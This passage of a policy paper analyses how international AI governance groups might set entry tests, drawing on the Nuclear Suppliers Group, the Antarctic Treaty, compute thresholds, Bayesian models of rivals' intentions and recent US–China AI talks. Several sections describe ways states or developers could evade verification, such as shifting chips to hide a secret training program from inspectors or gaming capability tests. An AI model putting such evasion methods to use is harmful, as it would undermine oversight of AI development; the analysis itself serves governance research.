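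China has argued publicly that the group has never admitted a state outside the NPT. Argentina and Brazil were in fact admitted while outside the treaty, but they had accepted a regional ban on nuclear weapons, whereas India would enter as a nuclear power. Other governments have also objected to India's position outside the treaty, so the objection is not merely a cover for protecting Pakistan.

Members again failed to reach consensus on India's application in 2025. In June 2026 Slovakia reaffirmed its "constructive approach" to the application (India Gazette, *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*), but one more supporter makes little difference while China is opposed. No country has joined since Serbia in 2013.

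Comparing 2008 with 2016 suggests that a formally equal veto is more useful to some members than to others. In 2008, Austria, Ireland and New Zealand gave way within days under US pressure. China also gave way that year, but it has now resisted India's membership for ten years. China may have become better able to withstand pressure, or it may have had more to lose, because membership would give India a permanent veto and the waiver did not.

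### Two readings of the waiver

The Bush administration presented the waiver as a way to bring India into the nonproliferation mainstream. There is some evidence for this. Inspectors have access to more of India's nuclear plants, India has promised to follow the suppliers' guidelines, and India, which was never likely to give up its weapons, has more to lose by testing them. Without the waiver, the group might have had no influence over India for another few decades.

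Kimball called the waiver "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions", and *Missed Opportunity* (Squassoni 2008) called it a serious blow to the nonproliferation regime. Under the 1992 rule, a country had to open all of its nuclear plants to inspectors to gain access to nuclear trade. Most countries had given up the option of nuclear weapons to meet that condition, but India got the same trade while keeping its weapons. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2016), experts are divided. Some argue that India was too important to ignore, while others argue that the waiver's supporters had strategic aims unrelated to nonproliferation.

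The group gave no such waiver to Pakistan, which is consistent with the strategic explanation and with Davis's finding that states relax entry terms for their security partners. But India also had a better export record, which would have favored it even if Washington had wanted nothing from it. The Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had run a network that sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

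The waiver seems to have improved oversight of India's civilian nuclear program but done little to restrain its military one. The damage to the group is harder to measure. Members still update their export control lists together, and many outsiders use the lists as a model. But developing countries continue to demand full-scope inspections "without exception", and the group has now made an exception for India.

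### Lessons for controls on AI

A few countries dominate the supply of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, so they could form a similar group. They would also be tempted to take one another's business. If one government made chip exports conditional on inspections and another did not, a buyer that disliked inspections would go to the second. An agreement to consult before selling what another member had refused to sell would reduce this problem, although each government would still make the final decision.

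AI chips are also dual-use goods. Before the NSG adds an item to its Dual-Use List, members ask whether countries seeking weapons have tried to get it, whether governments can control it, and whether controlling it would be useful. Advanced chips would probably pass this test, since they are physical goods with few makers. An AI model that anyone can download would fail it, however dangerous, because no government could get the copies back.

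Kimball's warning about uranium also applies to chips. Suppose a country has 100,000 advanced chips of its own and needs 80,000 for ordinary services. It imports 60,000 more for inspected data centers and moves most of its ordinary work there. It can then use 80,000 of its own chips in a secret program instead of 20,000, and inspectors will find nothing wrong at the sites they visit. The suppliers could prevent this only by requiring inspections of all the country's data centers, which is the AI equivalent of the full-scope rule that the Nuclear Suppliers Group waived for India.

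Access without a vote might suit a rival that the suppliers were unwilling to admit. China, for example, could buy chips for inspected data centers while the suppliers kept control of their own rules. India accepted such terms because it needed foreign uranium. A country that could make good chips itself would have less reason to accept them. The suppliers would also give up much of their leverage at the start. Once India had gained access to nuclear trade in 2008, the NSG had little left to offer it in return for signing a test-ban treaty.

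The order in which states join also matters when each new member gains a veto. China joined the NSG four years before the vote on India's waiver and has since been able to keep India out. If an AI group that required consensus admitted one of two rivals first, that state could permanently exclude the other. The group could avoid this by admitting both together, barring applicants from blocking each other, or deciding on admission by a large majority vote.

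### Where AI differs

The nuclear suppliers could judge India against the NPT, which defines who may have nuclear weapons and what other states must accept, so they knew exactly what they were waiving. No comparable treaty on AI exists, so a group of chip suppliers would have to write its own standard. A country it excluded could more easily dismiss that standard as a way to protect the suppliers' lead. Even the NPT is under strain. *The Bomb Wins Again* (Rauf, 2026) reports that the treaty's review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without consensus.

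India's conduct is also easier to check than an AI developer's would be. Inspectors can measure uranium and plutonium. Governments can count chips, but less reliably, and a developer can copy a finished model without using up any material. Earthquake sensors abroad would almost certainly detect a full-scale underground nuclear test, whereas training a forbidden AI system produces no comparable signal. A promise not to train such a system would therefore be much harder to verify than India's promise not to test.

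Nuclear technology changes slowly enough for the NSG's procedures. Members agree on changes to the lists once a year, and the IAEA publishes the combined changes every three years, according to slides the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) presented in May. Each government may act on the changes at once or wait for the IAEA's publication. In AI, such a delay could make a limit useless. If better algorithms halved the compute needed to build a given system every year, a developer could build it after three years with an eighth of the original amount, well below an unchanged compute limit.

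## Capability as the entry test: Antarctic research and AI compute

The Nuclear Suppliers Group considers whether a candidate can supply nuclear goods, but only as one factor among several. The Antarctic Treaty makes capability the formal test for a vote. Twelve governments, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the treaty in 1959 to keep the continent peaceful and open to science. An AI agreement could similarly give votes only to states with enough compute.

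### How a state earns a vote in Antarctica

Any member of the United Nations may join the Antarctic Treaty, but joining does not automatically give a state a vote. The 12 original signatories keep their votes whatever research they do. Under Article IX(2) of *The Antarctic Treaty* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1961), a state that joins later may take part in decisions only while it is conducting "substantial scientific research activity" in Antarctica, such as establishing a research station or sending an expedition.

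States with a vote are called consultative parties. *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty* (Ferrada, 2026) lists 29 of them among the treaty's 58 parties: the 12 signatories and 17 states that qualified later. They decide by consensus, as the nuclear suppliers do. They may also inspect any station in Antarctica at any time, a right the other parties lack.

An applicant must also have joined the treaty's environmental protocol. It submits evidence of its past and planned research, which the consultative parties discuss at their annual meeting. They must all agree before the applicant gets a vote. The treaty doesn't define "substantial". Ferrada finds that in practice members look at an applicant's published science, national program, logistics and cooperation with other countries.

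For a long time, applicants assumed they needed a station. Poland built one before it became the first state to qualify through research, in 1977, and most later applicants did the same. A station is expensive. Britain's Halley VI, which opened in 2013, cost about £26 million to build, and ships, fuel and staff add to that every year. But the Netherlands qualified in 1990 by using other countries' facilities, and Ukraine took over a British station before it qualified in 2004.

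A station is also a poor guide to how much research a country does. *Demonstration of "substantial research activity" to acquire consultative status* (Gray and Hughes, 2016) compared the number of beds at each country's stations with the Antarctic papers its scientists published from 2011 to 2015. The results ranged from 0.3 papers per bed to 41 for the Netherlands. Scientists from Canada, which had no station and no vote, published 713 papers. The median for consultative parties was 397, and the Czech Republic, which had qualified in 2014, had 153.

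### Why Canada and Belarus are still waiting

No state has qualified since the Czech Republic, though Belarus applied in 2019 and Canada in 2021. Canada publishes a lot of research but has no station. Belarus has a seasonal station and was on its 17th expedition in early 2025, according to Diplomatic Courier, but other countries have questioned the quality and visibility of its science.

The war in Ukraine has affected both applications. Ukraine opposes the application from Belarus, which supported Russia's invasion, while Russia and China have questioned whether Canada does enough research. The official record of the 2024 annual meeting lists "current political circumstances" as a reason for the lack of agreement on Belarus. Ferrada argues that the applications became linked, so opposition to one made opposition to the other more likely.

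Japan, which hosted the May 2026 meeting in Hiroshima, encouraged members to judge each application on its merits. Members considered applications from Canada, Belarus and Türkiye but reached no consensus on any of them, according to the *Host Country Communiqué* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Odessa Journal reported that Ukraine supported Canada and Türkiye, while India argued that either all the applicants should get a vote or none should. The next meeting is in May 2027.

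Since Poland's case, the members have disagreed about whether they can refuse a vote to a state that meets the research test. Shibata (2024) argues that such a state has a legal right to one. In 1977 Britain described the decision as admitting a new member, while the United States described it as acknowledging that the applicant had met the test. The US view prevailed, but all the members still had to agree that the applicant had met it. A member that wants to keep an applicant out for political reasons can therefore say that it doubts the applicant's research.

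Politics may not explain every refusal. Hughes, Gray and Ager (2024), in *Attainment of consultative status by parties to the Antarctic Treaty*, found that very low research output was enough for consultative status more than 20 years ago but no longer appears to be. They warn that the treaty system could lose legitimacy if states come to believe they have no effective way to gain a vote.

### What capability shows about a state

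A country that has paid for Antarctic research for many years has shown that it has a stake in the continent, the resources to act there and some staying power, but not that it will keep the treaty. A government that hoped to mine the continent might build the same station as one that only wanted to study the ice. In the signaling model, the station is close to a flat price, meaning that it costs both governments about the same.

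The treaty relies on inspections to deal with bad intentions. In January 2026, the United States inspected Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations, among other sites. The founders had good reason to doubt one another's motives during the Cold War, but they did not make entry depend on motives, which is hard to reconcile with M2.

In AI, capability could even be a bad sign. Suppose a state is equally likely to be cooperative or exploitative, and that 80 percent of exploitative states but only 40 percent of cooperative ones have built enough compute to qualify. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a qualifying state is cooperative is:

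(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.33

Other members would trust a state less for meeting the test. A capability test therefore makes sense only if the aim is to bring together the states whose actions matter most, and an agreement that uses one needs some other protection against cheating.

### Designing a compute test

A group could measure a country's capability by the number of chips it has or by the computation its developers use to train their largest system. Chips are easier to check, but a country could have many of them without developing any advanced systems.

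*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) addresses a similar problem in limiting the compute that companies use to make AI more capable. Westover and Sheffield prefer to count too much activity rather than too little, because companies would relabel their work to avoid the limit. A state that wanted a vote would have the opposite incentive and might describe ordinary computing as frontier development.

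The group would also have to decide which country a data center's compute counts toward. If an American company runs a data center in Malaysia, the chips could count toward either country's total. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) argues that states can enforce their rules more easily on data centers in their own territory, which favors counting by location. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), a later paper by the same researchers, treats the nationality of the companies that run the data centers as a separate level of control. Counting by ownership would give more weight to the governments that can put pressure on those companies.

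A country's total number of chips can be misleading if they are spread over many small sites. The size of its largest cluster is a better guide to whether it could train an advanced system. An H100, a leading Nvidia chip released in 2023, can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. If a developer uses 40 percent of that capacity for 100 days, each chip performs about 3.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would then take a cluster of about 29,000 chips, and one of 10<sup>25</sup> about 2,900.

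### Which countries would qualify

Lehdonvirta and colleagues recorded where six large cloud companies offered AI chips in October 2023. They looked for five Nvidia models and found three in use. The table shows which states would have qualified if one site with a given chip were enough.

| Oldest chip that counts | By location | By ownership |
|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 30 places, including Argentina, Peru and South Africa | United States and China |
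| A100 (2020) | 17 places, including India, Israel and Sweden | United States and China |
| H100 (2023) | United States and the Netherlands | United States, and China only if its companies had H100s abroad |

The ownership column is so short because three of the companies are American and three are Chinese. The location column depends heavily on which chips are counted. China had more sites with AI chips than the United States (27 to 22), but no H100s, because US export controls kept them out. A government that controls the supply of chips can therefore influence who meets a compute test.

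The census did not cover private clusters or Google's own chips, and it counted sites rather than chips. It is also three years old. The United Arab Emirates had no qualifying site in 2023 but has since begun building a very large AI campus with American partners.

In a dataset of AI supercomputers that the research group Epoch AI published in 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of total computing performance and China about 15 percent. The dataset covers only part of the world's supply, but if the same shares held worldwide, a rule requiring 5 percent of global compute would admit the United States, China and at most two other countries. *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) describes a common view of AI power that leads to a similar result. If a state must be able to build and reproduce the technology itself, only the United States and, to a lesser extent,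 China qualify.

### Who gains and loses from a compute test

A compute test would bring in the two leading AI states, the United States and China, without requiring either to approve of the other's values or form of government. This is its main advantage over the other entry tests, at least for an agreement to limit training. But the advantage depends on automatic admission. If existing members had to agree that a candidate had met the threshold, either state could block the other's allies, as members have done in Antarctica.

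Counting compute by ownership might produce a group of only two countries, which would hardly need an entry test. Counting it by location would admit more countries but still leave out most of the world. Of the 193 members of the United Nations, only 28 had any of the AI chips in the 2023 census, and South Africa was the only one in Africa. By contrast, the Antarctic consultative parties had 55 percent of the world's population in 2021, according to the Antarctican Society's *Membership growth in the Antarctic Treaty*.

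Exclusion would also be harder to justify in AI than in Antarctica. Nobody lives permanently in most of Antarctica, so a state that does no research there has few citizens directly affected by how others run it. An AI accident could harm people even in countries with no advanced chips.

### Building up to qualify

When a vote depends on capability, states may build it to qualify. Gray and Hughes note that countries have built Antarctic stations partly for this reason, often on the scarce ice-free ground where penguins and seals breed. About half of all stations are on the northern Antarctic Peninsula and nearby islands.

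An AI group could cause a similar buildup, and the incentive would be strongest for countries just below the entry threshold. Suppose the threshold is 100,000 chips and each chip costs $30,000. A country with 80,000 chips could qualify by spending $600 million, and it would do so if it valued the vote at more than that, even if it had little use for the chips. A country with 5,000 chips would have to spend $2.85 billion and would probably not try.

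The incentive to qualify reverses if membership is a burden. If members had to accept inspections and limits on training, a country with 95,000 chips might stop there to stay below the entry threshold, or its companies might rent computing power abroad. The group would then lack some of the states it most wanted to restrain.

A limit on compute would also conflict with the entry test. A member that cut its stock from 110,000 chips to 90,000 to comply with the agreement would lose its vote. The group could avoid this by letting members keep their votes once they had qualified, as happens in Antarctica, although the treaty's wording suggests that a state's vote lasts only as long as its research. The treaty's members have never agreed on a way to review one another's research, and under the consensus rule a member could block its own removal. But permanent votes would give a state influence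 long after it had stopped mattering to AI development.

### How algorithmic progress erodes a threshold

Better algorithms would weaken a membership threshold based on training compute, just as they would weaken a limit on training. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, published evidence of this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Anthropic used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

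That number is also the threshold in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that threshold in a single training run, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) in the Chinese technology outlet Jiqi Zhixin (机器之心). A country whose only leading developer did this could fail a compute test while having some of the most powerful AI systems in the world.

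Kaplan's figures leave some doubt about how far this has gone. In a forum discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" Claude models does not mean all, and he thinks the strongest ones probably used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If so, the threshold still captures the most capable frontier models, though it may not for long.

Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 that regulators lower the threshold to 10<sup>25</sup>. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, this tenfold reduction would offset about two years of progress, after which the group would need to lower the threshold again. By the earlier calculation, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations takes 2,900 chips, which would cost about $87 million at $30,000 each. Many governments could afford that, so a lower threshold would admit more states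 that were far from the frontier.

Counting a country's chips would be more robust than measuring its largest training run. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers also use it for experiments, data generation and later stages of training. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, adds that many algorithmic improvements work better at larger scale. In his hypothetical example, a new design makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a large one 4 times as efficient. A country with few chips would then gain less from a new algorithm than a leading AI state would.

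An entry test that required a fixed number of chips would become easier to pass as countries bought more of them. Requiring a share of the world total would solve that problem but limit the size of the group. A 5 percent minimum, for example, would allow at most 20 members.

### Measuring what models can do

A group could instead set its threshold by the capability of a country's AI models. One possible measure is pretraining loss, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed for a different purpose, helping AI companies decide when to slow down. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better.

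Kaplan objects that loss doesn't measure what models learn later through reinforcement learning, in which they practice tasks and receive rewards for success. On Anthropic's index, which combines many capability tests, OpenAI's o3 model scored 149 and its GPT-4.5 scored 137, even though GPT-4.5 had the better loss. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. A membership test based on loss could therefore admit a country with a weaker model and reject one with a stronger model.

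A combined index is closer to what the group wants to know, but the result would depend on which models it covered. Anthropic's best public model scored 179.4 in November 2026, and an unreleased one scored 186.3. If membership required a model within 10 points of the best, a country whose top model scored 170 would qualify if the group counted only public models. It would fall more than 6 points short if the group also counted Anthropic's unreleased model.

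A state that wanted a vote would also try to raise its score, and its developers could train a model specifically for the tests. It might also submit a copy of a foreign model that anyone can download, so the group would have to check who had trained it. Developers trying to stay under a limit would have the opposite aim. Kaplan argues that they could easily make their loss look worse, because customers don't pay for a low loss. To lower a combined capability score, they would have to make their product worse or lie.

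Reliable tests are becoming harder to design. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most useful for AI research are getting harder to measure. Kaplan proposes combining several measures and letting independent evaluators work inside AI companies, with access to unreleased models. Rival governments would find that difficult to accept, because evaluators able to confirm the capability of a country's best model would also learn how far ahead or behind that country was.

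## Including a rival to learn its intentions

When a government decides whether to let foreign evaluators into its AI companies, it reveals something about its intentions, even before any model is tested. The members of an AI group can observe this choice only if they offer it, and they will seldom offer it to a state they have excluded. M2 predicts that states will restrict membership when they doubt one another's motives, but those doubts are also a reason to include a rival, because exclusion stops much of the contact that could resolve them.

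Koremenos and colleagues come close to this argument in a footnote. Because a state's consent to central inspection is itself informative, they infer that states probably centralize some tasks to learn about one another's preferences. Their theory therefore contains two ways to reduce uncertainty about a state's preferences. A demanding entry requirement tests the state once, before it joins, while a central body can keep testing it afterward.

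Governments can still learn about a rival they exclude by spying on it, photographing its data centers from satellites and talking to its diplomats. But satellite images can show only that a data center is growing, not whether the rival government would let anyone inspect it. The case for including the rival depends on how much more members would learn by doing so.

### Proposals, incidents and small promises

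A state's proposals reveal little about its intentions if they require no sacrifice. In June 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, under which it would give up its bombs once controls were working. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed banning and destroying the bombs first. The American plan would have preserved the US monopoly during the transition, and the Soviet plan would have ended it before inspections began. Each government proposed what suited it, as it would have done whether its intentions were cooperative or exploitative.

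The same problem would arise with AI if the United States proposed freezing capabilities at today's level, or if China proposed that everyone share frontier research. A US offer to open its own military AI projects to inspection would be more informative, because a government with a secret program would be reluctant to make such an offer.

Members can also watch how a state handles accidents. In April 1986 the Soviet government said nothing in public about the explosion at Chernobyl for more than two days, until after monitors at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. This silence was poor evidence of hostility toward other countries, since the government withheld the news from its own citizens too. In August, Soviet scientists described the accident in detail at a meeting in Vienna. Foreign experts could compare this account with their own measurements, so it was much better evidence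 of candor than a report nobody could check.

A channel for discussing incidents may also go unused. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that it said was spying, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. He might have been hiding something, or his government might have been angry or slow to decide what to say.

Small promises are easier to observe, but an exploitative state has good reason to keep them until more is at stake. Suppose a cooperative state keeps each small promise with probability 0.95 and an exploitative one with probability 0.9. If members initially think a rival is cooperative with probability 0.4, ten kept promises in a row raise that probability only to 0.53. A single broken promise would lower it from 0.4 to 0.25.

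Strict monitoring can make kept promises even less informative. Koremenos and colleagues cite a model by Edward Schwartz and Michael Tomz in which strict monitoring encourages every member to contribute. With moderate monitoring, some members shirk, and the group can identify and exclude them. An AI group could hardly use moderate monitoring for its most important rules, because that would give an exploitative state a chance to train a forbidden system. The group could use it for minor rules, such as deadlines for reporting new data centers.

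### What a state reveals by accepting inspection

An offer of inspection is a stronger test. Suppose, for illustration, that members think a rival is cooperative with probability 0.4. They expect 80 percent of cooperative states to accept inspection, compared with 20 percent of exploitative ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the rival is cooperative if it accepts is:

(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.73

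If it refuses, the probability is:

(0.4 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.14

Members learn this much without sending inspectors abroad. But the result depends on how often exploitative states accept, as the table shows with the other assumptions held constant.

| Exploitative states that accept | Rival is cooperative, if it accepts | Rival is cooperative, if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.73 | 0.14 |
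| 40% | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| 60% | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

When exploitative states accept an offer of membership as often as cooperative ones, the states making the offer learn nothing about a rival's intentions from its answer. This could happen if inspectors visited only the data centers a government declared, or if the benefits of membership were so large that an exploitative state would risk discovery.

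An exploitative state may also accept because it underestimates the inspectors. North Korea admitted IAEA inspectors in 1992. The inspectors' samples indicated that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. When the IAEA asked to visit two more sites, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Treating its consent as proof of good intentions would have been a mistake, but the inspections would have exposed that mistake within a year. Inspectors of AI data centers would have no equivalent of a plutonium sample, so the group might be slower to discover a similar mistake.

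### When learning is worth its cost

Information about a rival is useful to the members only if it could change what they do. In the trust game described earlier, a cooperative state gains 3 if both sides hold back, 2 if it alone cheats, 1 if both cheat and 0 if it alone holds back. Suppose the members are cooperative and expect the rival to hold back if it is cooperative and cheat if it is not. If they think the rival is cooperative with probability 0.4 and learn nothing more, their best choice is to cheat, which gains them 1.4 on average.

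Now suppose they first offer inspection, and 20 percent of exploitative states would accept. The rival accepts with probability 0.44, in which case the members hold back. Otherwise they cheat. Their average gain is:

0.44 × (3 × 0.73) + 0.56 × (2 × 0.14 + 1 × 0.86) = 1.6

The offer is therefore worth 0.2 to them. If they would lose more than that by including the rival, they should exclude it despite what they would learn.

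The offer would be worth nothing if the group initially put the probability that the rival was cooperative at 0.1. Acceptance would raise that probability to 0.31, still below the 0.5 the group needs before it will hold back. Passing a second, independent test of the same strength would raise it to 0.64. A group that deeply distrusts a rival therefore needs a series of tests, and should not change its policy after a single friendly gesture.

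The offer would also be worth nothing if misplaced trust were disastrous. Suppose a state that held back alone lost 5, for instance because the rival gained a decisive lead in AI. The members would then hold back only if they put the probability that the rival was cooperative at 0.86 or more. They would learn just as much from the rival's acceptance, but it would raise their estimate only to 0.73, so they would not hold back.

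The risks of including a rival depend on what the members do together. A rival that joins safety tests may learn how other countries build their systems, while one that only attends talks about accidents will learn less. Delay is a greater danger in talks, because an exploitative state can prolong them while its developers keep working. If the other members could have agreed on limits without that state, a year of fruitless negotiation delays those limits by a year.

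A rival that has a veto can also obstruct the group from within. The Conference on Disarmament, a forum in Geneva that decides by consensus, has negotiated no treaty since 1996. Since 2009, Pakistan has blocked its talks on ending the production of material for nuclear weapons. The other members already knew that Pakistan feared a halt would preserve India's larger stock, so including Pakistan stalled the talks and taught them little new about its intentions.

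False reassurance may be the most serious drawback of including a rival. In 1935 Germany agreed to limit its navy to 35 percent of the size of Britain's. Germany gave up little at first, because it could not have built a larger fleet for several years. It later told Britain that the battleship *Bismarck* would displace 35,000 tons, when the true figure was nearly 42,000. British officials were wrong to find the agreement reassuring, because a government planning a war had as much reason to sign it as a peaceful one.

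### The trade-off between transparency and security

A cooperative state may refuse inspection because accepting it would be unsafe. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that an enemy could use the information to attack it or gain a military advantage. If no monitoring can do both, the two sides cannot reach an agreement even if both would prefer one.

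Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this problem in Iraq's weapons programs after the 1991 Gulf War, competition among the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. These arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. The theory therefore fits some of the most important cases, though the rivals in all of them had other reasons to arm.

Iraq shows that observers can misread resistance to inspection. In the 1990s the United States used the work of United Nations inspectors to gather intelligence on Saddam Hussein's security forces, and in December 1998 it bombed some of those forces' facilities. Iraq repeatedly obstructed the inspectors, and many governments concluded that it was hiding chemical and biological weapons. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found that Iraq had destroyed most of its stocks in 1991. The suspicion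 was reasonable, because Iraq had deceived inspectors about its earlier programs. But by the late 1990s Iraq also had a reason to keep inspectors out even if it had no forbidden weapons, since inspections could help the United States attack its security forces.

The danger is similar in AI. Inspectors in a data center might learn how developers trained a system, how far behind they were, or where a saboteur could do the most damage. Suppose these risks reduced the share of cooperative states that would accept inspection from 80 percent to 40 percent. Acceptance would raise the probability that the rival was cooperative from 0.4 to 0.57 instead of 0.73, and refusal would lower it to 0.33 instead of 0.14. Members who ignored the danger would greatly underestimate the chance that a rival that refused was cooperative.

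Narrower monitoring can reduce the problem. In July 1986 the Soviet Union let American scientists set up seismometers near its main nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. The instruments could detect an explosion without revealing how a warhead worked. The nearest AI equivalent would be a device that measured how much computation a cluster of chips performed but recorded nothing about the model. A cooperative state would have less reason to refuse it, so a refusal would be more informative. An exploitative state could still accept the device and train its forbidden system on chips the device did not cover.

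### The dispute over inviting China to Bletchley

Britain had to decide whether to include a rival when it hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak invited China, arguing that a serious AI strategy had to engage all the leading AI powers. His predecessor, Liz Truss, asked him to withdraw the invitation because she believed Beijing saw AI as a tool for state control and national security.

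Sunak's argument rested on China's capability, while Truss's rested on its intentions, which she thought were already clear. If she was right, Britain had little to gain from learning more, as in the example where members begin with a probability of 0.1. But Sunak could have replied that even an exploitative state may want to avoid an accident.

China sent a vice minister to the summit and signed its declaration, along with 27 other countries and the European Union. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) quotes the declaration's warning that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Signing showed that Chinese officials were willing to acknowledge this danger in public. But the declaration contained no limits, so an exploitative state would probably have signed it too, and China's signature did not show that it would accept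 limits.

On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments and leading companies agreed on plans to test models before release. China was not part of that agreement. Its absence protected the others' methods but also meant nobody found out whether China would let foreign experts test its companies' models. China's response would have been better evidence of its intentions.

Signatures at later summits were no more revealing. The United States and Britain signed the ministers' statement at the Seoul summit in May 2024, but China, which also attended, did not. In Paris in February 2025, China signed the declaration and the other two did not. Each country had then signed two of the three summit texts, so an observer judging them by their signatures would have had no reason to trust one more than another.

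### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

In Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). These arrangements promised more regular contact than a summit. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said the emphasis on working-level contact suggested an effort to make stability more durable. Regular contact could also help each government learn about the other, because officials can compare what their counterparts say with what they later do.

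US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the US-China AI dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. He wanted each side to be able to promptly warn the other of serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). But neither government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

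Agreeing to these arrangements revealed little, because an exploitative state would want them too. It would benefit from hearing about a rival's accident and could decide later whether to report its own. Suppose 95 percent of cooperative states and 85 percent of exploitative ones would agree. Agreement then raises the probability that a state is cooperative from 0.4 to only 0.43, while refusal would lower it to 0.18. By agreeing, Washington and Beijing each avoided giving the other a bad sign, which has some value, but they gave little evidence of good intentions.

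The channel could reveal more once an incident occurs. If a Chinese developer lost control of a system and Beijing reported it before American intelligence agencies could have known, US officials would have good evidence of candor. They would also learn something if their agencies detected an incident that Beijing never mentioned. Beijing could judge Washington in the same way, although a free press might expose an American incident before the government could report it.

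The two governments' accounts differed even on the dialogue's name. According to Berkowitz, the White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". The Chinese announcement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, still called the talks an AI dialogue. The name hardly matters, but the difference illustrates a problem with small promises. If only one side says a promise exists, an observer cannot tell whether the other side broke it or never made it.

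### What each side reported from Shenzhen

This problem was more serious after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails for AI, but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent described a more specific commitment to CNBC. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, quotes him as saying both sides agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. In its account of the meeting, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported an agreement on an action plan for US–China relations but none on AI.

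| Account | What the leaders agreed on AI | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trump, November 19 | Minimum guardrails would be good | What the guardrails are |
| Bessent, November 20 | Humans must be involved in military decisions, and no major operation may begin without one | What counts as major, and how anyone would check |
| Xinhua, November 19 | No agreement reported; Xi urged coordination on security risks and human control of AI | Whether China accepts either American description |

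The accounts are compatible, since Xi's call for human control could be China's version of what Bessent described, and official summaries often leave things out. But Beijing could later deny that it had made any commitment. When Xi met President Joe Biden in November 2024, by contrast, both governments announced that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the new understanding would work. Verifying compliance would be very difficult. A foreign government can sometimes see that an attack has taken place, but not whether an officer weighed the decision or approved a computer's recommendation in two seconds. An exploitative state could therefore make the promise and ignore it.

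Even a government that wants dominance might keep the promise, since it would not want a machine to start a war by mistake. Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" between the two countries. If he is right, the understanding may still prevent an accident, but it would require little of either side, so keeping it would reveal little about whether either would accept a limit on training.

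China had as much reason to study American intentions. After the meeting, Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. This position, like the US chip controls, is consistent with either a sincere fear of those attacks or a desire for dominance.

Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If both governments published the same text on military AI, each would know what the other had promised. They would learn more if each let the other's experts run an agreed safety test on one of its unreleased models. An exploitative government would be reluctant to allow this if the model had hidden military uses. However, a cooperative government might also refuse, to avoid revealing how advanced its model was.

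## When AI intentions lie with private developers

Private companies in the United States and China train the most advanced AI systems and own the unreleased models that some entry tests would examine. But most of the tests considered so far assess governments. A government could join an agreement in good faith and still break it because a company under its authority trained a forbidden system. Members therefore need to know what a candidate's government wants, what its developers want, and whether the government could make unwilling developers comply.

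A simple formula combines the three. Let g be the probability that the government means to keep a limit on training, d the probability that all its developers would comply by choice, and c the probability that the government could make them comply if they would not. If a government that wants to cheat can always find a developer to help it, then:

probability of compliance = g × (d + (1 − d) × c)

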